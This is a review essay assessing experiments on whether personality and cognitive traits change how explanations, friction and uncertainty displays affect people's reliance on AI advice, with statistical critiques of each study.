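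The doctors mostly kept their first answers. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 10% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 86%. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

Doctors with a higher propensity to trust technology reported more trust in the AI, and those who trusted it more followed its advice more. Through reported trust, each extra point on the five-point propensity scale was associated with switching to correct advice 2.5 percentage points more often and resisting wrong advice 3 percentage points less often. Trusting doctors therefore seem to have accepted advice more readily without being better at judging it. This does not support Lee and See's suggestion that high-trust people may adjust better to what a system can do.

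The effect is also small. A doctor had about six chances to gain from correct advice and two or three chances to lose from wrong advice, so one extra point of propensity to trust gives a net gain of less than a tenth of a case over 24 cases. Küper and colleagues write that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in switching to correct advice, but the test statistic they report implies about 6%. The 24.1% appears to be the correlation before squaring.

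The study has other weaknesses. The researchers had planned to model all the traits together, but that model fitted badly, so they tested each trait separately. The doctors also rated their trust after using the AI, so the ratings may partly reflect how much they had just relied on it. Need for cognition had no significant effect on trust or reliance. Küper and colleagues point out that the AI offered only a number, so doctors who enjoy effortful thinking had little to think through.

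### Predicting an outcome and choosing an interface

In the two studies of explanations, every participant who saw an explanation saw the same type. Such a study can show whether a trait predicts an outcome with that explanation. It cannot show whether people with different traits need different explanations. Consider two invented sets of results for the 15-mark test of understanding:

| | Highlighted words | Similar past comments |
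|---|---|---|
| Case A, low openness | 11 | 13 |
| Case A, high openness | 9 | 11 |
| Case B, low openness | 10 | 12 |
| Case B, high openness | 10 | 8 |

In case A, openness predicts understanding, but similar past comments work better for everyone, so tailoring gains nothing. In case B, openness does not predict understanding among people who see highlighted words, yet the two groups need different explanations. Nimmo and colleagues collected data only for the highlighted-words column. A study limited to that column would report an effect of openness in case A and none in case B, so a designer who used it to decide whether to tailor would choose wrongly in both cases.

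The same point holds in general. Let T be the trait score and let I be 0 for one interface and 1 for the other. Then

outcome = a + bT + cI + dTI,

where d is the trait-by-interface interaction. If everyone uses interface 0, the researcher can estimate b but learns nothing about d. If everyone uses interface 1, the researcher can estimate only the sum b + d. In the Vienna experiment that Cronbach described, results from the text alone would have given no hint that test scores mattered far more for the film.

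The 2025 study comes slightly closer to testing an interaction because each person decided first without the AI and then with it. It uses measures of change to test whether traits alter the effect of receiving AI help. But participants always received the prediction and the explanation together, in the second round, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effects of the prediction or of practice. It also doesn't compare two interfaces that a designer might choose between.

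### How much the "rabbit hole" conclusion establishes

Nimmo and colleagues concluded that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and asked whether personalizing explanations was a "rabbit hole". They suggested focusing on larger differences, such as those between data scientists, experts in a field and regulators. They also suspected that researchers study age and personality partly because the data are easy to collect.

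The study's design is too limited to support this as a conclusion about tailoring. All of the findings are compatible with Case B. They acknowledge testing only one type of explanation, and the crossover test described earlier needs at least two.

This evidence counts more strongly against proposals to use personality to predict who will trust a system too much and then give those people extra checks. These proposals work only if the trait predicts excessive trust under the ordinary interface, which a study with one interface can test. Agreeableness had a non-significant correlation of 0.145 with trust among 149 people. This does not prove that the correlation is zero, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.30. But even a correlation of 0.30 would sort only about 60% of people correctly, so Big Five scores predict trust in a system like this one too weakly to justify a questionnaire.

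Chung and Yang (2024) used personal characteristics to predict how people's trust changes as they use an autonomous system, and put 73.1% of people in the right category. This looks like a much better result, but how good it is depends on the sizes of the categories. If one category held 73.1% of the people, putting everyone in it would achieve the same accuracy. It would also give a weighted F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 0.62, compared with the 0.64 they reported.

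Studies also differ in which traits are statistically significant. Openness was the only significant trait in the 2024 model of trust. In the curved models from 2025, openness was significant only in combination with experience, while conscientiousness predicted the change in confidence on its own.

The conclusion also covers a limited set of traits and people. Neither study of 149 people measured need for cognition or propensity to trust technology, though the dermatologists' results suggest that propensity to trust technology predicts reliance slightly. Nearly all participants in the 2024 study had little experience with AI, and the 2025 study excluded anyone who failed the knowledge test. The effects of experience are harder to detect when its range is this narrow. Both studies used paid online volunteers whose mistakes had no consequences. People who do not care whether they are right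 may follow or ignore advice for reasons unrelated to their usual habits, which could hide a link with personality. However, other research has found that over-reliance is a stable habit barely linked to personality, so better samples might not change the result for the Big Five.

Even the best-supported finding, that older people understood the filter less well, gives designers little guidance. Nimmo and colleagues ask what kind of design would help older users. To answer that, researchers would have to test at least two designs with people of different ages and compare the results.

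## Experiments on whether traits change the effect of explanations

Since 2018, several teams have measured people's traits and varied the explanations they received. Traits seem to matter most when studies measure what people like or how they feel about a system. There is less evidence that traits matter for learning, and the least for correct reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

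### Preference and confidence

The earliest results come from recommender systems. In *Personalized Explanations for Hybrid Recommender Systems*, Kouki, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) showed users of the music site last.fm several styles of explanation for real recommendations. According to Conati and colleagues' summary of this early work, users generally preferred explanations about the music to explanations about similar listeners or friends, but how much they liked social explanations varied with their neuroticism. Naveed and colleagues (2018) showed people mocked-up camera recommendations and found that rational and intuitive decision-makers viewed the types of explanation differently.

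Both studies measured opinions of the explanations. *To Explain or not to Explain* (Millecamp, Htun and colleagues, 2019) instead measured how confident people were in playlists they had built with a music recommender. Explanations raised the confidence of people with a low need for cognition and lowered it for people with a high one. Users in that experiment had to open the explanations themselves. In the team's 2020 follow-up, the explanations were always visible, and need for cognition no longer made a difference. Openness mattered instead, both for whether people intended to use the recommender again and for how well they felt it helped them discover new music. A designer who had used the 2019 result to tailor explanations to need for cognition would have chosen the wrong trait for the similar recommender tested in 2020.

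Preference is a reasonable outcome to measure for a music recommender, which is largely meant to be enjoyed, but it is a poor guide for decisions that have right and wrong answers. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some worked without AI, some saw only its prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Participants found counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to reach the opposite decision, less understandable, but these explanations improved accuracy. Users allowed to choose the explanation they found clearest might therefore have missed the one that helped them most.

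### Trust and agreement

Faulhaber, Ni and Schmidt (2021), in *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System*, examined propensity to trust. Forty people used an assistant for public-transport passengers in virtual reality. Everyone tried both its trip planner and its connection-request feature, but only some participants received explanations. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and also inferred it from participants' behaviour. People with a higher propensity to trust reported more trust in the assistant, and explanations also raised reported trust, but neither effect appeared in the behavioural measure. These are two separate effects, and they don't show that the effect of explanations depends on a person's propensity to trust, which is the evidence tailoring would require.

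In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) measured agreement, which is closer to reliance. They showed 224 people 60 blurred photographs of objects, each with a label from a simulated AI, and asked them to rate their agreement with each label on a seven-point scale. Some participants saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy." Others also saw an empty reason ("because it looks like a trophy") or a meaningful one ("because it has a gold-colored cup and a white square base"). The AI labeled 48 photographs correctly. Its wrong labels were plausible because they came from an earlier group's second most common guesses.

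Pias and colleagues predicted that people high in neuroticism, and people uncomfortable with technology, would agree with the AI more when it gave no explanation. They predicted the reverse for conscientious people. The results supported the predictions for neuroticism and comfort with technology, but conscientiousness made no significant difference. Each extra point of neuroticism reduced the effect of a meaningful explanation on agreement by 0.13 points (standard error 0.06) and the effect of an empty explanation by 0.15. An empty explanation contains no information about the photograph, so people were probably reacting to the extra text instead of weighing the reason.

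Pias and colleagues concluded that designers should not give explanations to users with high neuroticism and low comfort with technology. That advice assumes that more agreement is better, although 12 of the 60 labels were wrong. The paper does not separate agreement with right labels from agreement with wrong ones. Suppose explanations lowered such a user's average agreement by 0.4 points. Agreement with the 48 right labels could have fallen by half a point while agreement with the wrong ones stayed the same, in which case the explanations did harm. Or agreement with the right labels could have stayed the same while agreement with the wrong ones fell by 2 points, which would be a large improvement in judgement.

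### Attention and learning

Conati and colleagues measured how much students learned from their tutoring program, which teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, a set of values has to obey certain rules. When the program predicted that a student was learning poorly, it offered a hint, such as advice to use the reset button less. Students in the explanation group could click a button to see why they had received the hint, then read further pages about how the program had classified them and chosen its advice.

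The researchers recruited 72 students and excluded 25 who worked well enough that the program gave them no hints. Of the remaining 47, 30 could open explanations and 17 in a control group could not. An eye-tracker in the monitor recorded how long each student looked at the explanation pages. The 24 students who opened any explanations looked at them for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, with a range from under a second to 140 seconds. Students with a higher need for cognition looked longer, and the trait accounted for about 28% of the variation in attention (p = 0.008).

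The attention result concerns only students who had explanations, so it doesn't show whether a trait changes the effect of explanations. Need for cognition did not significantly change how much explanations helped students learn. Between a test before using the program and a similar one afterwards, students achieved on average 49% of their possible improvement with explanations and 45% without, a difference well within chance (p = 0.7). Students with explanations nevertheless trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again.

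Conscientiousness was the only characteristic that significantly changed the effect of explanations on learning (p = 0.035). Students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations, while those high in it tended to learn less. Conati and colleagues suggest that conscientious students follow hints even without an explanation, while others need a reason to follow them. They propose actively offering explanations to less conscientious students and perhaps withholding them from the rest. The group later tested personalized explanations in the same program.

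The evidence for this proposal is weak. The researchers tested 11 characteristics one at a time and had not predicted that conscientiousness would be the one to matter. They corrected for the number of outcomes but not for the number of characteristics. With 11 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 43%, and a simple correction would require a p-value below 0.0045. They also measured personality with the same ten-item test as Nimmo and colleagues.

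The comparison has another flaw. In the analysis of learning, the researchers dropped the six students who never opened an explanation, because explanations could not have affected them. But the control group presumably also included students who would have ignored explanations, and the researchers could not identify and drop them. The 24 remaining students may therefore have differed from the 17 controls from the start. Comparing all 30 with the controls would have avoided this problem but made the average effect smaller.

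Reading proficiency gave a stronger result, though for a different outcome. Students who scored high on a vocabulary test rated the hints as less confusing with explanations than without, while students who scored low rated them as more confusing (p = 0.0016). With 11 characteristics and nine ratings of the hints, there are 99 possible tests. If these were independent, at least one would produce a p-value that small by chance about 15% of the time. The result also makes sense, because the explanations contain a lot of text. But reading proficiency is an ability rather than a personality trait, and the outcome is a rating rather than learning, which the explanations did not significantly change for either group. Conati and colleagues suggest a version with less text and more graphics for weaker readers. If strong readers did just as well with that version, the system could give it to everyone.

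Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found a different pattern in a nutrition task. According to Cau and Spano, people saw an explanation before deciding, without a recommendation from the AI, and those with a high need for cognition learned more from it. This would favour tailoring only if another design worked better for everyone else.

### Correct reliance

For correct reliance, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest test of a prediction made in advance. Its first experiment measured over-reliance in 340 people, who had to pick the real exit from four in a series of mazes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully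 could spot the mistake.

Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to matter less to people with a high need for cognition, who might think hard with or without them. They preregistered a test of this interaction for the hardest mazes and did not find it (estimate 0.35, 95% interval −0.76 to 1.49). The interval is wide enough to include a substantial difference between people, so the result doesn't show that need for cognition is irrelevant. On average, explanations clearly reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes, with an estimate of 1.74. The researchers suspect that these mazes were so laborious that nearly everyone was tempted to accept the AI's answer.

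An unplanned analysis of medium-sized mazes did find that explanations made less difference to over-reliance as need for cognition rose. Even if this result holds up, designers could still show the path to everyone.

Improving the explanation had a much larger effect. In a small exploratory experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Few real decisions allow such an obvious sign of error, but where one is possible, giving everyone the same explanation can prevent the wrong acceptances that tailoring is supposed to reduce.

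In a study of 288 people on loan decisions, which are harder to check than mazes, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with a low and a high need for cognition. Both groups gave explanations less priority than the facts about the applicant, but more than the AI's prediction and confidence. The researchers suggest that differences between the groups may fade as tasks become more complex, and that future studies should look at other user characteristics as well as personality.

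The same researchers at the University of Cagliari then reported a crossover in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), which reanalysed data from 146 people in the loan study and 96 in a study of job applications. They compared local explanations, which show how much each fact about an applicant influenced the prediction, with model-centric ones, which give rules or describe the model's general behaviour. They also compared predictions made with high and low confidence.

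When the AI was right, its stated confidence mattered most. High confidence nearly tripled the odds that the person would make the correct decision, and a local explanation raised those odds by a further 46%. The interaction with need for cognition appeared when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. These are the shares of wrong predictions that people followed:

| | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
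|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 28% | 11% |
| High need for cognition | 17% | 24% |

Tailoring requires this kind of result. Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details help less analytical people resist a doubtful prediction, while more analytical people use the same details to convince themselves that it is right. They propose withholding or rewording local explanations for people with a high need for cognition when the AI is unsure.

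The interaction barely reached significance (p = 0.041) and is based on 133 decisions. Each participant in the loan study saw two wrong, low-confidence predictions, so its 146 participants alone should have produced 292 such decisions. The paper does not explain the gap, although one table heading mentions the "tails" of need for cognition, which may mean the analysis kept only people with extreme scores. The percentages are also hard to match with the published coefficients, which imply that 62% to 81% of people followed the wrong predictions in the hiring task. The lower figures would roughly fit the loan task, but the paper does not present them that way.

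A significant interaction also does not show that each explanation is better for one group. Over-reliance fell among people with a low need for cognition and rose among people with a high need, but neither change was significant by itself (p = 0.10 for the fall, and about 0.2 for the rise, as implied by the coefficients). Local explanations could easily help one group and make no difference to the other.

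Cau and Spano describe their analysis as confirmatory, with hypotheses specified in advance. However, they predicted only that need for cognition would change the effect of explanations, without saying in which direction, and they tested this on data they had already analysed in two earlier papers. Neither paper had found that people with a high need for cognition made better decisions. A confirmed hypothesis is less convincing when the researchers have already seen the data, even if they wrote the hypothesis down before testing it.

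If the percentages are nevertheless accurate, local explanations increase errors by 7 percentage points among people with a high need for cognition when an unsure AI is wrong. When the AI is right, they increase accuracy by about 6 points according to the text, or about 9 according to the coefficients for low-confidence predictions. Those gains are averages for all users, because the paper did not test need for cognition on correct predictions. If they apply to this group too, the gains and losses cancel out when the AI is right in somewhere between 43% and 54% of its low-confidence cases. An AI that is unsure between two answers should be right about half the time, so withholding the explanations would barely improve this group's accuracy.

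### How large an interaction these studies could detect

The following table gives the approximate number of people in each combination of trait group and interface. These numbers assume a split at the median and, where the actual sizes are not known, equal groups. The next column gives the smallest interaction, in standard deviations of the outcome, that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting, based on the standard errors in the discussion of sample sizes above. Using exact trait scores instead of a split lowers this minimum by about a fifth.

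| Study and outcome | People per combination | Detectable interaction | Predicted in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulhaber and colleagues, trust | 10 | 1.8 | Trait chosen in advance |
| Pias and colleagues, agreement | 37 | 0.9 | Yes, with a direction |
| Conati and colleagues, learning | 8 to 12 | 1.8 | No |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, over-reliance in hard mazes | 42 | 0.9 | Yes, registered |
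| Cau and Spano, accuracy on loans, two explanations compared | 24 | 1.1 | Research question only |
| Cau and Spano, over-reliance, reanalysis | About 33 decisions | Not comparable | Yes, without a direction |

An interaction of 1.8 standard deviations is very large. To produce one in the tutoring study, explanations would have had to raise learning by 0.9 standard deviations in one half of the students and lower it by 0.9 in the other. The average effect of explanations in that study was 0.12 standard deviations.

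Traits may affect how people feel about explanations more than what they do with them, but some of this contrast could come from noisier data on reliance. In the hard mazes, each person saw only three wrong suggestions, so an individual's over-reliance could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Attitude questionnaires can usually give a steadier score.

Repeating the Cagliari comparison with new participants and more wrong predictions per person would help distinguish these possibilities. If individual over-reliance rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 140 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the reported interaction. Detecting the 7-point harm to people with a high need for cognition would take about 800 people. Designers would need evidence of that harm before withholding an explanation from anyone.

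## Experiments on whether traits change the effect of uncertainty displays and friction

Friction makes people do some work before they accept advice, so it may be most helpful to people who are willing to do that work. Researchers have examined this by measuring need for cognition, most prominently in a 2021 experiment. They know much less about who benefits from uncertainty displays.

### Friction in a nutrition task

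Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to make meals lower in carbohydrates. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested removing another.

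Each participant used two designs, assigned at random. Two of the designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation that estimated how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One of these also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three designs added friction:

- On demand: participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- Update: participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
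- Wait: participants saw the advice after 30 seconds.

A sixth design offered no AI. The table gives the results for questions on which the AI was wrong.

| | Immediate advice | Friction | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | |
| Got both choices right | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong suggestion | 30% | 26% | |

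Friction made a significant difference in the first three rows but not in the last. People who had friction still did much worse than people who had no AI to mislead them. The three kinds of friction didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether it's better to make people wait or make them answer first.

Across all questions, including those the AI got right, friction did not significantly improve accuracy. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with friction and 56% without it. Since three quarters of the advice was right, these averages imply that people followed right advice about 67% of the time with friction and 72% without it. Friction made people better at telling right advice from wrong, with d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, rising from about 0.22 to 0.49. But they also rejected more right advice, which was three times as common as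 wrong advice.

Participants rated the friction designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, though neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off between liking and performance mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with designs they liked and trusted more. That correlation may partly reflect differences between people rather than designs, because someone who trusts the AI will follow more of its wrong advice under any design. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a prediction that doctors and lawyers may put up with friction, while users of consumer products will usually abandon it.

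### Who benefited from the friction

After their first block of questions, participants answered four questions about need for cognition, and the researchers split the participants into two groups at the median score. These results are again for wrong advice.

| | Low need for cognition: immediate | Low: friction | High need for cognition: immediate | High: friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 9% | 26% | 8% | 29% |
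| Followed the wrong ingredient | 50% | 37% | 77% | 57% |
| Got both choices right | 3% | 6% | 2% | 11% |

Friction significantly improved all three results for people with a high need for cognition, but only the first result for people with a low one. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that friction benefited people with a high need for cognition more, but they analysed the two groups separately and did not report testing whether its effect differed between them.

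Friction increased how often people got both choices right by 9 points in the high group and 3 points in the low group. In a rough test using the published figures, the difference between those gains has a p-value of about 0.15. The corresponding p-values are about 0.5 for following the wrong ingredient and 0.6 for choosing the right one. The experiment is therefore compatible with friction helping both groups equally.

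People's preferences show the clearest sign of an interaction. People with a high need for cognition preferred immediate advice (3.75 against 3.44 for friction), while the others slightly preferred friction (3.86 against 3.73). The same rough test gives a p-value of about 0.05. As with explanations, the trait seems to matter more for opinions of the interface than for decisions.

Later writers have also misread the result. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites the experiment for the claim that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to over-rely. In the table above, when advice was immediate, they followed wrong advice 50% of the time, compared with 77% in the high group. This wasn't because they judged the advice better. They chose some other wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% in the high group, and their overall accuracy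 implies that they followed right advice less often too. A designer who believed the citation would add extra checks for the group that already followed less advice, both right and wrong.

There are two smaller reasons for caution. People filled in the trait questionnaire after using one of the designs, so a tiring first block may have affected their answers. The researchers also excluded 49 people who mostly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate, which may have removed some of the participants least willing to make an effort.

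### The inequality argument

Buçinca and colleagues split their sample by need for cognition because they worried that friction might widen the gap between users. Across all questions with AI advice, people with a high need for cognition got both choices right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the rest. If friction helps the high group more, the gap grows even if everyone gains something, and a designer who looks only at the average will miss it.

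When the AI was wrong, friction widened the gap between the groups on one outcome and narrowed it on another. A 1-point lead for the low group in getting both choices right became a 5-point lead for the high group. The difference in following the wrong ingredient fell from 27 points to 20, because the group that followed it more often without friction improved more.

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people with a low need for cognition gained less from friction than people with a high need for cognition. This is a reason to consider tailoring, since one uniform design may leave some users with little benefit, but it doesn't show that another design in the experiment would have served the low group better. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter friction for this group, who didn't seem to mind the friction they had. The experiment didn't test that design.

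The formula for the gain from perfect tailoring gives at most half a percentage point here. If the designer cares only about questions on which the AI is wrong, friction was better for both groups, so tailoring gains nothing. If the designer cares about getting both choices right across all questions, immediate advice was slightly better for both groups (44% against 43%, and 25% against 21%), so tailoring again gains nothing. The half-point gain comes if the designer cares about choosing the right ingredient across all questions. On that measure, friction did better in the high group (68% against 66%) and immediate advice did better in the low group (45% against 44%), but these differences are small enough to be chance.

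Some kinds of friction may work poorly for people low in need for cognition. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2024), which developed an adaptive policy that took need for cognition into account, found that people low in the trait were unlikely to request advice offered on demand. Someone who never requests the advice is in effect working without AI. In the nutrition task, people without AI found the right ingredient in only 42% of all questions.

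### Friction with language models

More recent experiments give little evidence that stricter friction would help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. Three of the five plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered questions about the plan, and rated it again. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

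Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load. Doing both exercises, the strictest design, was no better and may have been worse. People thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a designer who followed their preferences would again have chosen a less effective interface.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured need for cognition and open-minded thinking. Both traits, along with familiarity with generative AI, affected how likely people were to revise their judgement of the AI's work. Over-reliance depended mainly on which questions the interface displayed. This is a reason to look for a better question for everyone, at least until an experiment shows that different people need different questions.

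Another form of friction is leaving out part of an explanation so that the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments on this, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a graph and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the AI's explanations, but if full explanations work better for everyone, this difference is no reason to show anyone partial ones.

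*Graphionale* (2026) tested an interaction directly. It compared a language model's reasoning written as text with the same kind of reasoning drawn as a graph. This changes the explanation's format rather than adding friction, but a graph may also demand effort from the reader. As need for cognition rose, graphs reduced over-trust more (p = 0.009) but also increased under-trust more (p = 0.032). The trait did not significantly change the effect on appropriate trust or on correcting errors. People with a high need for cognition seem to have become more sceptical in general, as Ruth did when a delay made her impatient. On verbal problems, they also rated the graphs almost one point lower for usability, which resembles the dislike of friction in the 2021 experiment.

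Chatbot users can also choose what kind of help to ask for. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people with a higher need for cognition were less likely to ask the language model for the answer while learning (odds ratio 0.52, 95% interval 0.33 to 0.82). This result doesn't show whether the study's remedies, a reward and feedback on people's own thinking, worked better for people with a higher or lower need for cognition.

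This result also seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that people low in need for cognition rarely requested advice. Both results would make sense if these people choose whichever option takes less effort, which may mean skipping the advice in a decision task and asking for the answer in a learning task. If so, a designer would need to know how much effort each option takes before using the trait to make useful predictions.

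### Uncertainty displays and switching

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but did not make them more accurate.

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, studied both uncertainty displays and the people using them. Fifty participants, mostly young and highly educated, judged whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw the model's raw confidence as a percentage, a third saw a percentage calibrated to match how often the model is right, and a fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency. For example, out of 100 similar lesions, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51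 of those would really be benign.

Only people who saw the frequency were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was more confident. But no display reduced over-reliance. When people's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 44% of cases without uncertainty information, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency. With only 86 such cases, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72).

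People judged the advice poorly overall. When the AI contradicted their first answer, they switched 53% of the time, whether that answer was wrong (154 of 289 cases) or right (46 of 86). Paying attention to the model's confidence may not have helped much, because the model was sometimes confident when it was wrong. On one lesion, it was wrong with a raw confidence of 94%, while 86% of participants were right at first.

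People differed widely in how often they switched, from never to always. Cao and colleagues ran a regression on all 375 disagreements to look for reasons. The odds of switching rose by about 6% with each year of age, and more than doubled with each point on the scale of self-reported familiarity with probability and statistics. Gender, familiarity with AI and self-reported trust in AI did not help to predict switching and dropped out of the model.

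The regression combines switches to right and wrong advice, so it can't show whether older or more statistically confident people judged the advice better or just accepted more of it. Accepting more advice would still have helped them in this task, because the AI was right in 77% of the disagreements, but it could do harm with a less accurate AI. The researchers also didn't test whether age or familiarity with statistics changed the effect of any display. The evidence for age is also weak, since only six participants were over 35.

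Age is a demographic characteristic and familiarity with statistics is closer to knowledge or skill, so neither is a disposition. The study's only measure resembling propensity to trust is the rating of trust in AI, which had no detectable effect.

Cao and colleagues nevertheless outline a personalized system that could show the calibrated percentage when it predicts that a young user with little knowledge of statistics will reject a confident suggestion. People who saw that display switched more often, but display type as a whole was not a significant predictor (p = 0.10).

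People's confidence in their own first answer predicted more consistently whether they would switch. Each extra point of confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 lowered the odds of switching by about 4%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different task. People adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. This confidence varies from case to case, so an interface could have users rate it during use and wouldn't need a personality questionnaire.

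### Propensity to trust and personality

No published experiment appears to test whether propensity to trust or the Big Five traits change how confidence numbers, verbal hedges or highlighted text affect reliance. Some researchers have instead worked on users' trust during use. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, aims to reduce the inappropriate reliance that trust causes.

Existing data on need for cognition come close to providing such a test. In the Cagliari studies of loans and job applications, everyone who received advice saw the AI's confidence, so there was no comparison without it. The nutrition experiment included that comparison, because only one of its two immediate-advice designs displayed confidence. The two designs gave similar results on average, and Buçinca and colleagues combined them when they compared people by need for cognition. Analyzing them separately would provide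 a first, small test of whether the trait changes the effect of showing a confidence number.

A new study would need far more people than the skin-lesion experiment, which had about 12 per display. Splitting them at the median of a trait would leave about six per group for each display. The new study would also have to count switches to correct advice separately from switches to incorrect advice.

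Without those separate counts, a designer might give hedges only to trusting users, such as Ruth from the earlier example. Suppose a hedge on every answer made Ruth and Tom each reject a fifth of the right advice and a fifth of the wrong advice they would have followed. Ruth's correct decisions would fall from 69 to about 61, and Tom's from 60 to 54. Ruth would lose more because she had been following more of the right advice.

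## Experiments that assign the interface by a measured trait

A few researchers have built tailored interfaces and tested them on people whose traits they had measured or inferred. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tested one in a tutoring program in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. They knew of only two earlier studies that had designed and tested personalized explanations of an AI's behaviour. The same year, a team at Harvard trained a program to choose the kind of help each person received. Three of these four studies report better learning or better decisions, but none separates the benefit of using the trait from the benefit of a better interface.

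### Explanations that open by themselves

Bahel and colleagues built on the earlier experiment with the same tutoring program. In it, students low in need for cognition looked less at the explanations, and students low in conscientiousness seemed to learn more when explanations were available. Students low in both traits would therefore tend to skip explanations that might help them. The researchers wanted to get these students to open the explanations and keep reading.

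In the original program, students had to click a button on the hint to open the explanations, which filled six pages of a separate window. The researchers tried two ways of getting more students to see the explanations. One briefly disabled the hint's close button, so that opening the explanations was the only option. The other automatically opened the first page next to the hint. Pilot users preferred the second, but the window was so prominent that they read it before the hint and got confused. The researchers then made the hint stand out more and added a sentence explaining the window's purpose.

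A confirmation box was meant to keep students reading. If a student tried to close the window within 27 seconds, the box described the value of the explanations and asked whether the student still wanted to close the window. This threshold was the median time that students with a high need for cognition had spent in the window in the earlier study.

Applicants took online tests of need for cognition and conscientiousness, and only those who scored below the medians of the earlier study's 72 participants could take part. The cut-offs were 0 for need for cognition, on a scale from −36 to 36, and 5.5 for conscientiousness, on a scale from 1 to 7. A conscientiousness score of 5 therefore counted as low, even though it is above the middle of the scale. Of 39 recruits, 23 used the personalized version and 16 used the original. Three of the 23 never received a hint, which left 20 in that group.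 The paper does not mention random assignment.

In the original version, 7 of the 16 students opened the explanations and 3 went past the first page. In the personalized version, 14 of the 20 went past the first page. Students looked at the explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint in the personalized version and 6.6 seconds in the original (p = 0.001). This eye-tracking comparison covers 16 and 14 students, because the researchers dropped three whose data were lost and three outliers.

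The gap between the averages depends heavily on the outliers. Two of them, both students with the original version, spent 171 and 227 seconds per hint on the later pages alone. Including those two would raise that group's average to at least 31 seconds. The typical student still differed, since 9 of the 16 never opened an explanation. The researchers' test compares ranks, and by a rough calculation it would stay significant (p of about 0.004) even if these two students ranked above everyone with the personalized version. Both also learned very little despite their long reading times.

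Automatic opening probably accounted for most of the effect. Students who had the first page opened for them looked at it for about 12 seconds per hint, close to the 13 seconds for those who chose to open it. The confirmation box appeared for 10 of the 20 students, and 7 dismissed it. Four of those 7 had already spent more than 27 seconds in the window earlier, so they had seen most of the material. The 3 who did not dismiss it stayed for another 10, 20 and 28 seconds. Students generally looked at the page for between 5 and 40 seconds the first few times it opened, but for at most 5 seconds from the fourth time on.

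### A very large effect on learning

Students took a test before and after using the program. They achieved 70% of their possible improvement with the personalized version and 20% with the original (p < 0.001), after the researchers removed one outlier from each group. The difference is 2.88 standard deviations.

That result is hard to believe. In the earlier study, access to explanations made a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, and students without explanations achieved 45% of their possible improvement. In this study, the comparison group could open explanations at any time but achieved only 20%. Selecting students who were low in both traits may explain part of the drop. But an effect this large, from half a minute of extra reading per hint among 34 students, should be replicated with random assignment before anyone designs a product around it.

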